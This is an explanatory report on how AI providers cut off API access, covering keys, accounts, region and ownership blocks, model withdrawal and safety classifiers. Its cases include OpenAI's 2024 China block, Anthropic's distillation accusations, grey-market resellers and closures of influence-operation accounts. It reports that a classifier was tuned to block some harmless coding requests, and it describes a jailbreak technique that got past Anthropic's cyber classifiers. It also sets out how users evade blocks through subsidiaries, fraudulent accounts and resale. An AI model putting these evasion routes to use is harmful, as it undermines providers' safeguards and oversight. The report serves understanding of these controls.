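# Revocation of API access by AI model providers: the cases and what they show

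## What can an AI provider switch off, and how?

An AI provider, such as OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) or Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), runs AI models on servers it controls and sells access to them. Many people use these models through a chat window, but much of their use happens inside coding tools, help desks and other products. The makers of these products send their users' questions to the provider over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The customer never holds the model itself and must send a new request for every answer.

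Revocation is a provider's deliberate decision to stop answering requests from one customer, a group or everyone. Since 2024, providers have withdrawn or announced plans to withdraw access from users in countries they do not serve, accounts tied to state propaganda, competitors and, in June 2026, every user of two models at once. The effect of revocation depends on where the provider can stop a request and how many separate routes lead to the same model.

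### The path of a request

A business that wants to build on a model opens an account with the provider and creates an API key, a long string of characters that its software uses as a password. One account can hold many keys. Billing and usage limits apply to the account, which OpenAI calls an organisation.

Suppose a travel firm has an app that answers questions about bookings. When a traveller types a question, the firm's software adds the firm's instructions, the name of the model to use and the firm's API key, then sends it all to the provider's address.

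According to *Errors*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of Anthropic's API servers, rejects any message of more than 32 megabytes. A message that reaches the servers can still fail for several reasons, each with its own code number: something is wrong with the key (401) or the customer's billing (402), the key lacks permission for what the software wants to do (403), the thing requested does not exist (404), or the account has hit a rate limit (429). If nothing fails, the model generates an answer and the server returns it with a unique request ID, which the firm can give Anthropic's support staff if it needs help with that exchange. The app then shows the text to the traveller, who may never learn which company's model wrote it.

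### Six levers

A provider can step in at six places along this path.

An AI provider can cancel an API key, after which software using that key gets a 401 error. Customers can also disable their own keys. Anthropic's *Update API Key* function lets them set a key to inactive or archived, which is useful when a key has leaked. Cancelling a key does little by itself to remove a customer, because the account stays open and its owner can create another key. OpenAI's *Error codes*, the company's guide to failed requests, recommends doing so when an old key no longer works. The guide also lists the same error for mistyped and deactivated keys, so a customer's software cannot distinguish a decision by OpenAI from a typing mistake.

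Closing the account is the stronger measure, because every key under it stops working. OpenAI lists a deleted organisation, and removal from one, among the causes of a 401 error. The firm's travellers also lose the service, although the provider has no complaint against them and probably does not know who they are.

A provider can block a region by refusing requests that come from it. OpenAI's servers return a 403 error to requests from countries missing from its published list of places where its service may be used. The block depends on where a connection comes from, not who is making it, so OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns customers from supported countries that they may lose access while they are abroad. The block may also refuse requests from supported places by mistake. In *Unsupported_country_region_territory error*, a thread on OpenAI's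 developer forum, a developer reported that their company's servers began to get this error just after moving to a data centre in California. Another user suggested that the databases which match internet addresses to countries had the new address wrong. This is one complaint with an unconfirmed cause, but any block that relies on such databases will repeat their mistakes.

The provider can also leave the account open but reduce the number of requests it will serve. Every account already has a limit, and OpenAI assigns each organisation a monthly usage limit in addition to any limits the customer sets for itself. If the provider lowers the limit, the customer's product slows down or fails for some users while still working for others. The customer can tell from the error that it has hit a limit set by OpenAI, but not whether its own traffic grew or OpenAI lowered the limit.

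Model withdrawal removes one model for all customers but leaves the provider's other models available. Software that requests the withdrawn model by name fails until someone switches it to another. A provider can target a revocation only by something it can detect, such as a key, an account, an address or a model's name, so it may withdraw a model from everyone because it can't single out the users it needs to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended two models for all customers in June 2026 because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

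The last option, refusing one kind of request, depends on detecting what each request is about. Providers refuse such requests partly by training the model to decline them and partly by using classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of the two models it had suspended, to block requests that might help someone attack computer systems. Amazon researchers had found a prompting technique that got past these classifiers and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer's product keeps running.

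This is the most precise of the six, but it also lets the most misuse through. The 99% is Anthropic's own figure, and it covers one technique rather than cyber misuse in general. Anthropic also writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. To compensate, it sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless, reasoning that a minor jailbreak will then unlock only those requests and not the dangerous ones. As a result, the new classifier flags more innocent coding and debugging work than the old one did.

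The table compares the ways a provider can cut off access. The speeds listed are what is technically possible, since the provider's servers check each new request, but a contract can require the provider to wait much longer.

| Lever | Who loses access | How fast it can act | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a key | Any software that uses the key | In principle, from the next request | The account, its other keys and any new key |
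| Close an account | One customer and the users of its product | In principle, from the next request | Other accounts and other routes to the model |
| Block a region | Everyone who seems to connect from there | As soon as the provider changes its list | Connections that seem to come from a supported country |
| Cut capacity | One customer, in part | As soon as the provider lowers the limit | Requests below the new limit; other routes |
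| Withdraw a model | Every customer of that model | At once on the provider's own servers | The provider's other models |
| Refuse one kind of request | People who send such requests, and some who send harmless ones like them | At once if a classifier already covers the kind; under three weeks for Anthropic's new classifier in June 2026 | All other requests |

Some ordinary interruptions can look like revocation to a customer. Outages and overloads are unintended, and software that waits and tries again will usually get through. A usage limit blocks a customer who has sent or spent too much until they slow down, pay or obtain a higher limit. Providers also retire old models on a schedule and flag this in advance, as Anthropic has done by marking Claude Sonnet 4.5 "deprecated" in a list of its models.

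### Three routes to the same model

The travel firm in the example bought its access directly from the company that made the model. This is called first-party access, and with it the maker controls all six levers. Many businesses instead buy resold access, where another company sells them access to the same model. The reseller is usually a cloud platform where they already rent computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all sell Claude this way.

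When a cloud company resells access to a model, it takes over some of the controls. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several makers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates Bedrock, which means it runs the servers, checks customers' credentials, sets the limits and sends the bill. Under its *Abuse detection* policy, AWS may also suspend a customer who does not respond to its questions about a suspected violation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS does not give the model's maker the prompts and answers it retains. A maker trying to find a particular abusive customer on Bedrock would therefore have to rely largely on AWS.

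Anthropic sells a hybrid too, called Claude Platform on AWS. Customers sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model, so either company can stop a request. The hybrid, Bedrock and Anthropic's own API each have separate capacity, and Anthropic notes that customers can run work on more than one of them and switch when one fails. Customers who set this up to handle busy days are also partly protected against a cut-off, because AWS sets their Bedrock limits, which do not change if Anthropic reduces what it will serve on its own API.

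The separation has limits. When the maker withdraws a model altogether, customers can lose access through resellers too. Anthropic's plan for bringing back Fable 5 in July 2026 was to restore it on its own services first, then on the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A maker's country restrictions may also apply to resold models. In *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site, a customer said that the Claude models and Meta's Llama models had disappeared while Mistral's remained, and that AWS's support staff attributed this to a Russian tax address. Nobody has verified the account. If it is right, the block was based on the customer's tax address, which would make it harder to evade than a check on internet addresses.

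With bring your own key, each user of an application opens a personal account with the provider, creates a key and pastes it into the application, which sends that user's requests under that key. The provider deals with the user, not the application's maker, so the user's key still works if the provider closes the maker's account. To shut the application out completely, the provider would have to act against its users one at a time, or find a way to recognise and refuse the application's traffic.

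Windsurf, a coding tool, used both workarounds in 2025, when Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's first-party capacity for Claude 3.x models with less than a week's warning. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), published by Windsurf's owner, Cognition, says that Windsurf turned to other companies that ran the same models, but that they had too little capacity to meet all the demand at such short notice. It also says that Windsurf told users on its free plan to bring their own keys. Cursor, a rival coding tool, faced a similar prospect in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying it. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* relayed a report that Cursor's users could continue with their own OpenAI keys or go through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI dropped the plan in December, so Cursor never had to rely on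 either workaround.

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that bring your own key would not have restored several of Cursor's most convenient features, because they depend on model access that runs through Cursor itself. It also moves the cost and paperwork onto each user. An experienced programmer may not mind, but the travel firm's customers are not going to open accounts with an AI company to ask about a hotel booking, so this is hardly an option for most consumer products.

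### What no revocation reaches

All six levers act on requests at a server that somebody controls, so a maker can't switch off a model that runs without sending requests to the maker or a reseller. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and some makers publish theirs for anyone to download. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on top of it, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor's copy would keep running even if Moonshot closed every account it has. A stolen copy of a private model would be out of reach for the same reason. A maker can get a copy on a reseller's servers switched off, but where the reseller operates the servers, as AWS does for Bedrock, the maker probably needs the reseller to act.

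Revoking access does not affect answers the provider has already delivered. Code that a model wrote last year keeps running in the products that contain it, and a rival keeps whatever it has learned from the model's answers. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* recounts that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in 2026 that his AI company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI can refuse to supply more outputs, but it cannot remove the effects of the old ones from xAI's models.

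The same difficulty is more pressing with AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes a series of steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, without a person approving each one. On the AWS hybrid, Anthropic lets an agent session run for up to six hours without user input before someone has to renew its credentials. Its own first-party service has no such limit. Each new step needs another response from the model, so a revocation that covers sessions already under way should halt the agent at its next step. The revocation doesn't undo earlier steps, so emails have still been sent and deleted files are lost unless someone kept a backup. Any ordinary program the agent started on the customer's own computers also keeps running until someone finds and stops it, because it makes no calls to the model.

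## Did blocking unsupported countries stop access from them?

In early 2024 China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but Chinese start-ups were building products on OpenAI's models. Chen's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* quotes an industry insider who said that these start-ups also brought OpenAI revenue. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Securities Times report that OpenAI had enforced its limits lightly. On 24 June 2024 OpenAI began emailing customers whose requests seemed to come from unsupported countries to say that it would now enforce the list.

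### The email and the 9 July block

OpenAI emailed customers that its data showed traffic from a region it did not support and that it would take "additional measures" to block such traffic from 9 July, according to the text in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*. Customers who wanted to keep the service would have to connect from a supported region. They had about two weeks, and the block took effect on the announced day, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

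The email did not name any countries. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported that the change would end access from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. Heise's *OpenAI warns Chinese* noted that Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela were also missing from the list of supported countries, but heise did not know whether customers there had received the warning. Nearly all the reporting is about China.

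Reports differ on how many countries were on the list at the time. Securities Times (2024) counted 161 countries and regions, and Chen wrote of "over 160". Yicai, which cites the same newspaper, gives 188, and South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access* gives "over 188". A copy of the list from OpenAI's website in June 2026 has 188 entries, but it is two years too late to settle the 2024 count. The lower figure may come from an older version of the list. China is not on the list under either count.

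OpenAI did not explain why it acted when it did. A spokeswoman said that the company was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, which only repeats the email. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear. It noted that OpenAI had announced in May that it had cut off at least five covert influence operations, and that the US government was pressing to limit Chinese access to advanced AI. Securities Times suggested legal compliance and data security as reasons. It also reported industry speculation about Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who had joined OpenAI's board earlier that month. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. GZERO Media saw no government action that forced OpenAI to do this and guessed that the decision was a precaution.

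### Why developers in supported countries got the warning

Providers can use signs of location other than a request's internet address. OpenAI blocks customers who pay by a method from an unsupported country, and according to heise this applies even if they connect from somewhere else. OpenAI also warns that people who go online in an unsupported country may still get the error after they return home.

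An API request carries the IP address of the computer that passes it on, which may be in a different country from the person who typed the question. The provider may therefore serve someone it means to exclude, or accuse a customer who has done nothing wrong.

The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning and tried to comply, but had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one was producing the flagged traffic. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team indicated that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. They made up about 5% of the developer's traffic, and a small program running on Cloudflare's network apparently caused them. Cloudflare runs such programs in data centres close to their users, so one visitor in Hong Kong may have been enough to make a request leave from there.

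A developer wrote in *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that their app already restricted traffic and that the support team's reply was not very helpful. They had made changes but did not know whether these worked, and would find out after 9 July, when OpenAI might suspend the account.

格隆匯's *7月9日執行!OpenAI停止不支持國家API,國內大模型將迎新機遇?*, an article from a Chinese financial news service, reports similar complaints on Reddit from users abroad, who said they had received the email without using any connection in the countries concerned. One suggestion was that OpenAI had widened its automatic detection. These individual accounts don't show how often OpenAI made this mistake, but customers who received the email had to prove that they had not connected from an unsupported country, with little help from OpenAI.

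### What stayed open in China

According to Yicai, Chinese customers could reach OpenAI's models mainly through OpenAI's own API or Microsoft Azure, the cloud platform on which Microsoft resells them. OpenAI blocked access only through its own API. Microsoft told South China Morning Post that nothing had changed for eligible customers in Hong Kong, who would continue to use models running in data centres elsewhere. It said the same about China as a whole the day before the block took effect, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*, and added that OpenAI was an independent company that made its own decisions.

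Azure was open only to eligible customers, but 格隆匯, citing the Chinese magazine Caijing, reported that China's leading technology companies had all already bought access to OpenAI's GPT models through it. The companies best placed to compete with OpenAI were therefore the least affected. The block mainly affected individual developers and small start-ups, including those that Securities Times described as little more than a shell around OpenAI's models.

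Some of these smaller users expected to keep using OpenAI's models. Several people at Chinese technology companies told Chinese media that they could find a way around a ban, though a person at a Chinese model maker thought this would depend on how strictly OpenAI enforced it. According to an automatically generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), some Chinese developers reported no immediate impact. This is weak evidence because the article appeared on 26 June, before the block began.

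Chinese model companies treated the email as a sales opportunity. Within a day, Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a "special house-moving plan" for OpenAI's customers, with training courses and 150 million free tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill usage). Baidu offered 50 million tokens for its Ernie model, plus extra tokens to match any credit a customer had left with OpenAI. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million. SiliconFlow, which runs other companies' models, made several small open models permanently free.

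How many developers accepted is unknown. Tom's Hardware doubted that they needed to move while Azure stayed open (*Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*). An industry insider quoted by Securities Times predicted that start-ups without their own technology would fail and that Chinese companies would speed up their own research. A year later, AFP reported that the absence of US products had spurred the growth of Chinese models (*US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Dawn, 2025).

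However, the absence of US products is a wider cause than the July 2024 block, since China had itself long blocked ChatGPT. According to 格隆匯, Chinese companies had built more than 100 models with over a billion parameters by March 2024, and they were fighting a price war before OpenAI sent its email. Beijing was also encouraging these companies. The block probably gave them some customers and a good argument against relying on an American supplier, but the industry was already growing quickly.

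### From location to ownership

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China either, but a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a supported country and buy access there. A region block would let the subsidiary through because its address was genuine. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that companies from restricted regions were still using its services in this and other ways.

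Anthropic responded by extending the ban from places to owners. It now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Claude is not available, wherever that organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic would therefore refuse a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company even if all its employees and servers were in Singapore. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a firm with a smaller Chinese stake.

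Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. First, Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad can't easily resist that pressure on its parent. Second, companies could use Claude's answers to build competing models through distillation. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder.

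The ownership rule is harder to enforce than a region block. An API request includes an internet address but doesn't show who owns the customer. Nor did it show the user's nationality when a US order made that relevant in June 2026. Anthropic has to determine ownership from company records and the customer's own declarations, and a customer who wants access has a reason to conceal it.

Press reports suggest that large companies still gained access. In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had unauthorised access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also named ByteDance.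 Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and shutting down accounts that broke the rules. The claims about the two companies rest on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's response implies that the problem was real.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic gave figures for part of this unauthorised use. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude to train their own models. It said they had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's answer. The table gives the figures for each laboratory, with shares calculated from Anthropic's minimum figures.

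| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Share of the total | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning; grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Coding; use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding; use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but accounts for by far the smallest share. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The region block and the ownership rule didn't delay MiniMax's access to the new model by more than a day.

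Anthropic wrote that it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same actors. It has not published the underlying data, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post it argued that these laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for US controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges indicates how much access the laboratories had, but not how much their models improved as a result.

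Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a longer dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is itself a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the laboratories distilled a competitor's model, through accounts opened under false pretences, from a country where Anthropic sells nothing. The false accounts would break Anthropic's terms however the laboratories used the answers.

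ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* raises a different objection. It says Anthropic describes the resale networks as though a few Chinese laboratories had designed them to extract American models, when the laboratories are only some of the customers in a much larger and quite open grey market. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports this. One network it found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. If ChinaTalk is right, the accounts Anthropic closes belong mostly to resellers who have many other customers and therefore good reason to replace them.

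Anthropic did not date the campaigns, so it is unclear how much of the traffic came after the ownership rule of September 2025. In the February post, it also said it had tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most often. In mid-June 2026, according to The News International, Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distillation on a massive scale. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesman, told Wired for *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company uses identity verification and works to disrupt the resale networks.

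### What buyers of unofficial access receive

The size of the grey market in China is uncertain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's report that China has tens of thousands of such sellers. That number is third-hand and its basis is unclear.

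In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what such sellers deliver. They studied "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer official models without regional limits and don't disclose where their access comes from. Among papers from two AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the same addresses and identified 17 services in 187 research papers, mostly by authors at institutions in places such as China. Both conferences took submissions before July 2024, so unofficial resale was probably common before OpenAI tightened its block.

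They then bought access to eight models from each of three of the services, for a total of 24 combinations. To check that each service supplied the model it advertised, they compared its answers to a set of questions with the known response patterns of many models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model. Some requests for GPT-5 seemed to go to a small Chinese model, GLM-4, while two of the mismatches pointed to a larger model than the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model they were testing, the check was correct 96% of the time, so errors in the method can't account for most of the mismatches.

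A service could pass this check and still perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through the three services, even though its answers matched the right model each time. The researchers could not establish the cause. On maths and science questions, one of the three services came within about 3 percentage points of the official results on average. The operators of 15 of the 17 services did not disclose verifiable identities, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper. The researchers tested only three popular services for performance and do not extend the results to the others.

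A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared 20 resale services with the official APIs for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It flagged services whose answers to knowledge questions differed from the official API's by more than a set threshold. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and in at least one case the customer paid for the extra tokens.

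These results don't describe the Chinese market directly, because the researchers sent every request from the United States and did not pick services at random, mostly choosing ones with English websites that accepted ordinary cards or PayPal. A service that failed the comparison had not necessarily swapped the model, since different settings or added instructions can also change the answers. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 pairings of service and model had gained or lost a flag, so a single check may not show how a service will behave next month.

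### Did the blocks matter anyway?

The blocks did not stop access from unsupported countries. A defender of the blocks could reply that they were never likely to, and that making access harder and less reliable is enough.

Prices are evidence against part of this defence. If the blocks had made Claude scarce in China, resellers should be able to charge more than Anthropic does, but ChinaTalk found access on sale for as little as 10% of the official price, to buyers well beyond the AI laboratories. Such a deep discount suggests that some sellers either do not pay the full price or do not deliver the full model. Wu and colleagues found a difference between cheap and expensive services that is consistent with some sellers not delivering the full model. Buyers get less reliable access, since the service may disappear or its answers may come from a different model.

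That is a serious drawback for an ordinary business. A travel firm in Shanghai that built its booking assistant on a grey-market supply could not be sure which model was answering its customers, and would have nobody to hold responsible if the service closed. A Chinese model that it can buy openly may well be the better choice, even if it is somewhat weaker. So the blocks probably do work on companies that want a dependable supply, but partly by sending them to the Chinese competitors that US policy is meant to hold back.

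A laboratory that wants training data, by contrast, can check samples, discard bad ones and change suppliers when one disappears. The fake models are also irrelevant to the 16 million exchanges, because Anthropic observed that traffic itself and the answers came from Claude. One stated aim of Anthropic's ownership rule was to prevent distillation, and there is no good evidence that the rule has done so.

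The blocks may still have kept access from unsupported countries lower than it would have been. Measuring that would require knowing how much traffic came from those countries before and after each change. Providers can count the requests they refuse and the accounts they catch, but successful evasion looks to them like ordinary traffic from a supported country.

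## Did closing accounts stop state influence operations?

A region block can't stop a propagandist who connects through a supported country, so the provider has to find the account and close it based on how it is used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes the first such closures that the company made public. In February 2024, after sharing information with Microsoft, OpenAI closed the accounts of five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its services to look up information, translate, and find errors in code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help, and warned that it would not be able to stop all misuse.

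Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) describes five that the company had cut off in the previous three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, while STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth. The operators used the models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. They also made mistakes, such as posting the model's refusal messages on social media.

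By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including scams and hacking groups. It has kept publishing such cases, most recently in August 2026.

### How a provider finds an operation

According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), operators usually turn to a model after they have set up email addresses and fake profiles but before they post anything. The provider can therefore read drafts that a social network never sees. It can't see where the drafts are posted, so its investigators have to search the internet for matching text.

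An AI provider's first lead on an influence operation often comes from another company. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed several websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation it calls Storm-2035. OpenAI followed this lead to ChatGPT accounts and found that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. It passed the information to Meta, which owns Instagram, and Meta tied the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland in 2021, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

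A single request rarely shows that a user is part of an influence operation, since translating an article or writing a caption is ordinary work. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over time. Once it is confident that it has found an operation, it closes the accounts and gives other companies details that help them recognise it. OpenAI cannot remove the operation's fake profiles, so they stay online unless the social networks take them down.

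### The scale for measuring reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Ratings run from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest) and depend on how many platforms an operation uses, whether its content spreads beyond the community where it started, and whether mainstream media pick it up.

In OpenAI's reports, Category 1 means an operation is active on one platform and nobody outside the operation takes up its material. Category 2 usually means it is active on several platforms without spreading significantly to outside audiences, although OpenAI also uses it when some real people respond on a single platform. Category 3 means the operation is active on several platforms and shows signs of reaching real audiences, and Category 4 means its material appears in mainstream media. None of the five operations in the May 2024 report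 was rated above Category 2.

The scale measures how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. It also covers the whole operation, including material that no AI model wrote, so a low rating does not measure what closing the accounts achieved.

### Four operations

The table follows four operations through the same steps, based on OpenAI's account of each.

| Operation | Who ran it | What the model was for | How OpenAI found it | Accounts closed | Reach |
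|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z (2024) | Someone in the United States, possibly a commercial firm | Fake biographies, analysis of posts, replies in many languages | Its own investigation | "A cluster" | Top of Category 2 |
| Stop News (2024 and 2025) | Apparently a Russian marketing company | Articles, comments and images, later video scripts | A Meta threat report | "A cluster", then "a set" | Category 3, later lowered to 2 |
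| No Bell (2026) | A user probably in Russia, with a manager | Articles and posts on African politics | A lead from Meta | One | Low end of Category 4 |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | Operators very probably in Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | An investigation into AI-generated posts | "A cluster" | Low end of Category 3 |

The A2Z operation got its name because it so often praised the government of Azerbaijan. Its operators used OpenAI's models through the API to run fake profiles on X and Facebook. OpenAI identified about 150 profiles and suspected there were more. The most-followed profile it found on X had 222 followers, and most posts there got fewer than ten reactions. Real people sometimes replied, often to disagree.

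Stop News published articles on websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI first rated the operation Category 3 because organisations including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire seemed to have agreed to "information partnerships" with the British sites. It lowered the rating to Category 2 after the French government agency VIGINUM and independent researchers found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add announcements of the partnerships to the organisations' websites without their knowledge.

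The No Bell user wrote long articles criticising the West, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation did badly on social media, where one of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. It reached Category 4 only because news sites had accepted the articles.

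The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked on its website were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Some of their Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

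OpenAI does not trace any of these four operations to a government. Its clearest evidence of state involvement concerns China. One account it closed belonged to a person with links to Chinese law enforcement. A separate group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Governments can buy propaganda from contractors, so a commercial operator may have a state customer, but providers can rarely see who is paying.

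OpenAI also rarely says how many accounts it closed. "A cluster" could mean five or five hundred, so readers cannot compare the size of these closures or tell whether they are growing.

### What the operators lost

A2Z provides the best evidence that closing accounts can interrupt an operation. OpenAI closed its accounts in early June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. The profiles that OpenAI had identified then stopped posting and did not resume during the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some started again in late August. A few of the new posts showed signs of being written by AI, but OpenAI's models had not produced them.

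OpenAI attributes the silence to how much A2Z depended on AI. The operators had used its models to invent personas for their profiles, read other users' posts, and draft and correct replies. OpenAI estimates that a similar operation would once have needed a large team of human writers. A2Z had apparently not hired such a team, so nobody could take over when it lost access to the models.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI shared information with other companies when it closed the accounts, so action by X or Facebook may also have contributed. The operators may have stopped because they knew they had been noticed, or moved to profiles that OpenAI hadn't found. Elections also weren't A2Z's main focus, so its silence during the voting probably mattered less than the dates suggest.

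Closing accounts did less to disrupt operations that used AI for only part of their work. The International Burke Institute's website did not depend on ChatGPT, and closing the accounts removed neither the site nor the Telegram channels. The operators lost a convenient way to write promotional posts, which a person or another model could still write.

Fish Food, a Russian operation from the February 2026 report, suggests that the writing itself matters little. Its main user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely reason for the difference. If so, removing the larger account from X would damage the operation far more than ending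 its access to ChatGPT.

### Operators who came back

The quickest return to ChatGPT in OpenAI's reports was by a network in Rwanda that posted in favour of the ruling party before the July 2024 election. Some of its accounts on X posted hundreds of times an hour. Researchers at Clemson University exposed the network and OpenAI closed its ChatGPT accounts, but the operators created new ones and kept generating similar comments. OpenAI found and closed some of the new accounts too.

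Stop News returned after OpenAI closed its first set of accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had closed a second set, which were writing for websites posing as the same outlets as before. The operators now asked for few images. VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply when Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators may have learned from the reports that such images gave them away.

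The operators had also moved into video. Typically, they gave ChatGPT a long Russian text to turn into a news script and translate into French. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. A computer-generated newsreader was already praising Russia on the operation's TikTok channel in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI announced the first closures.

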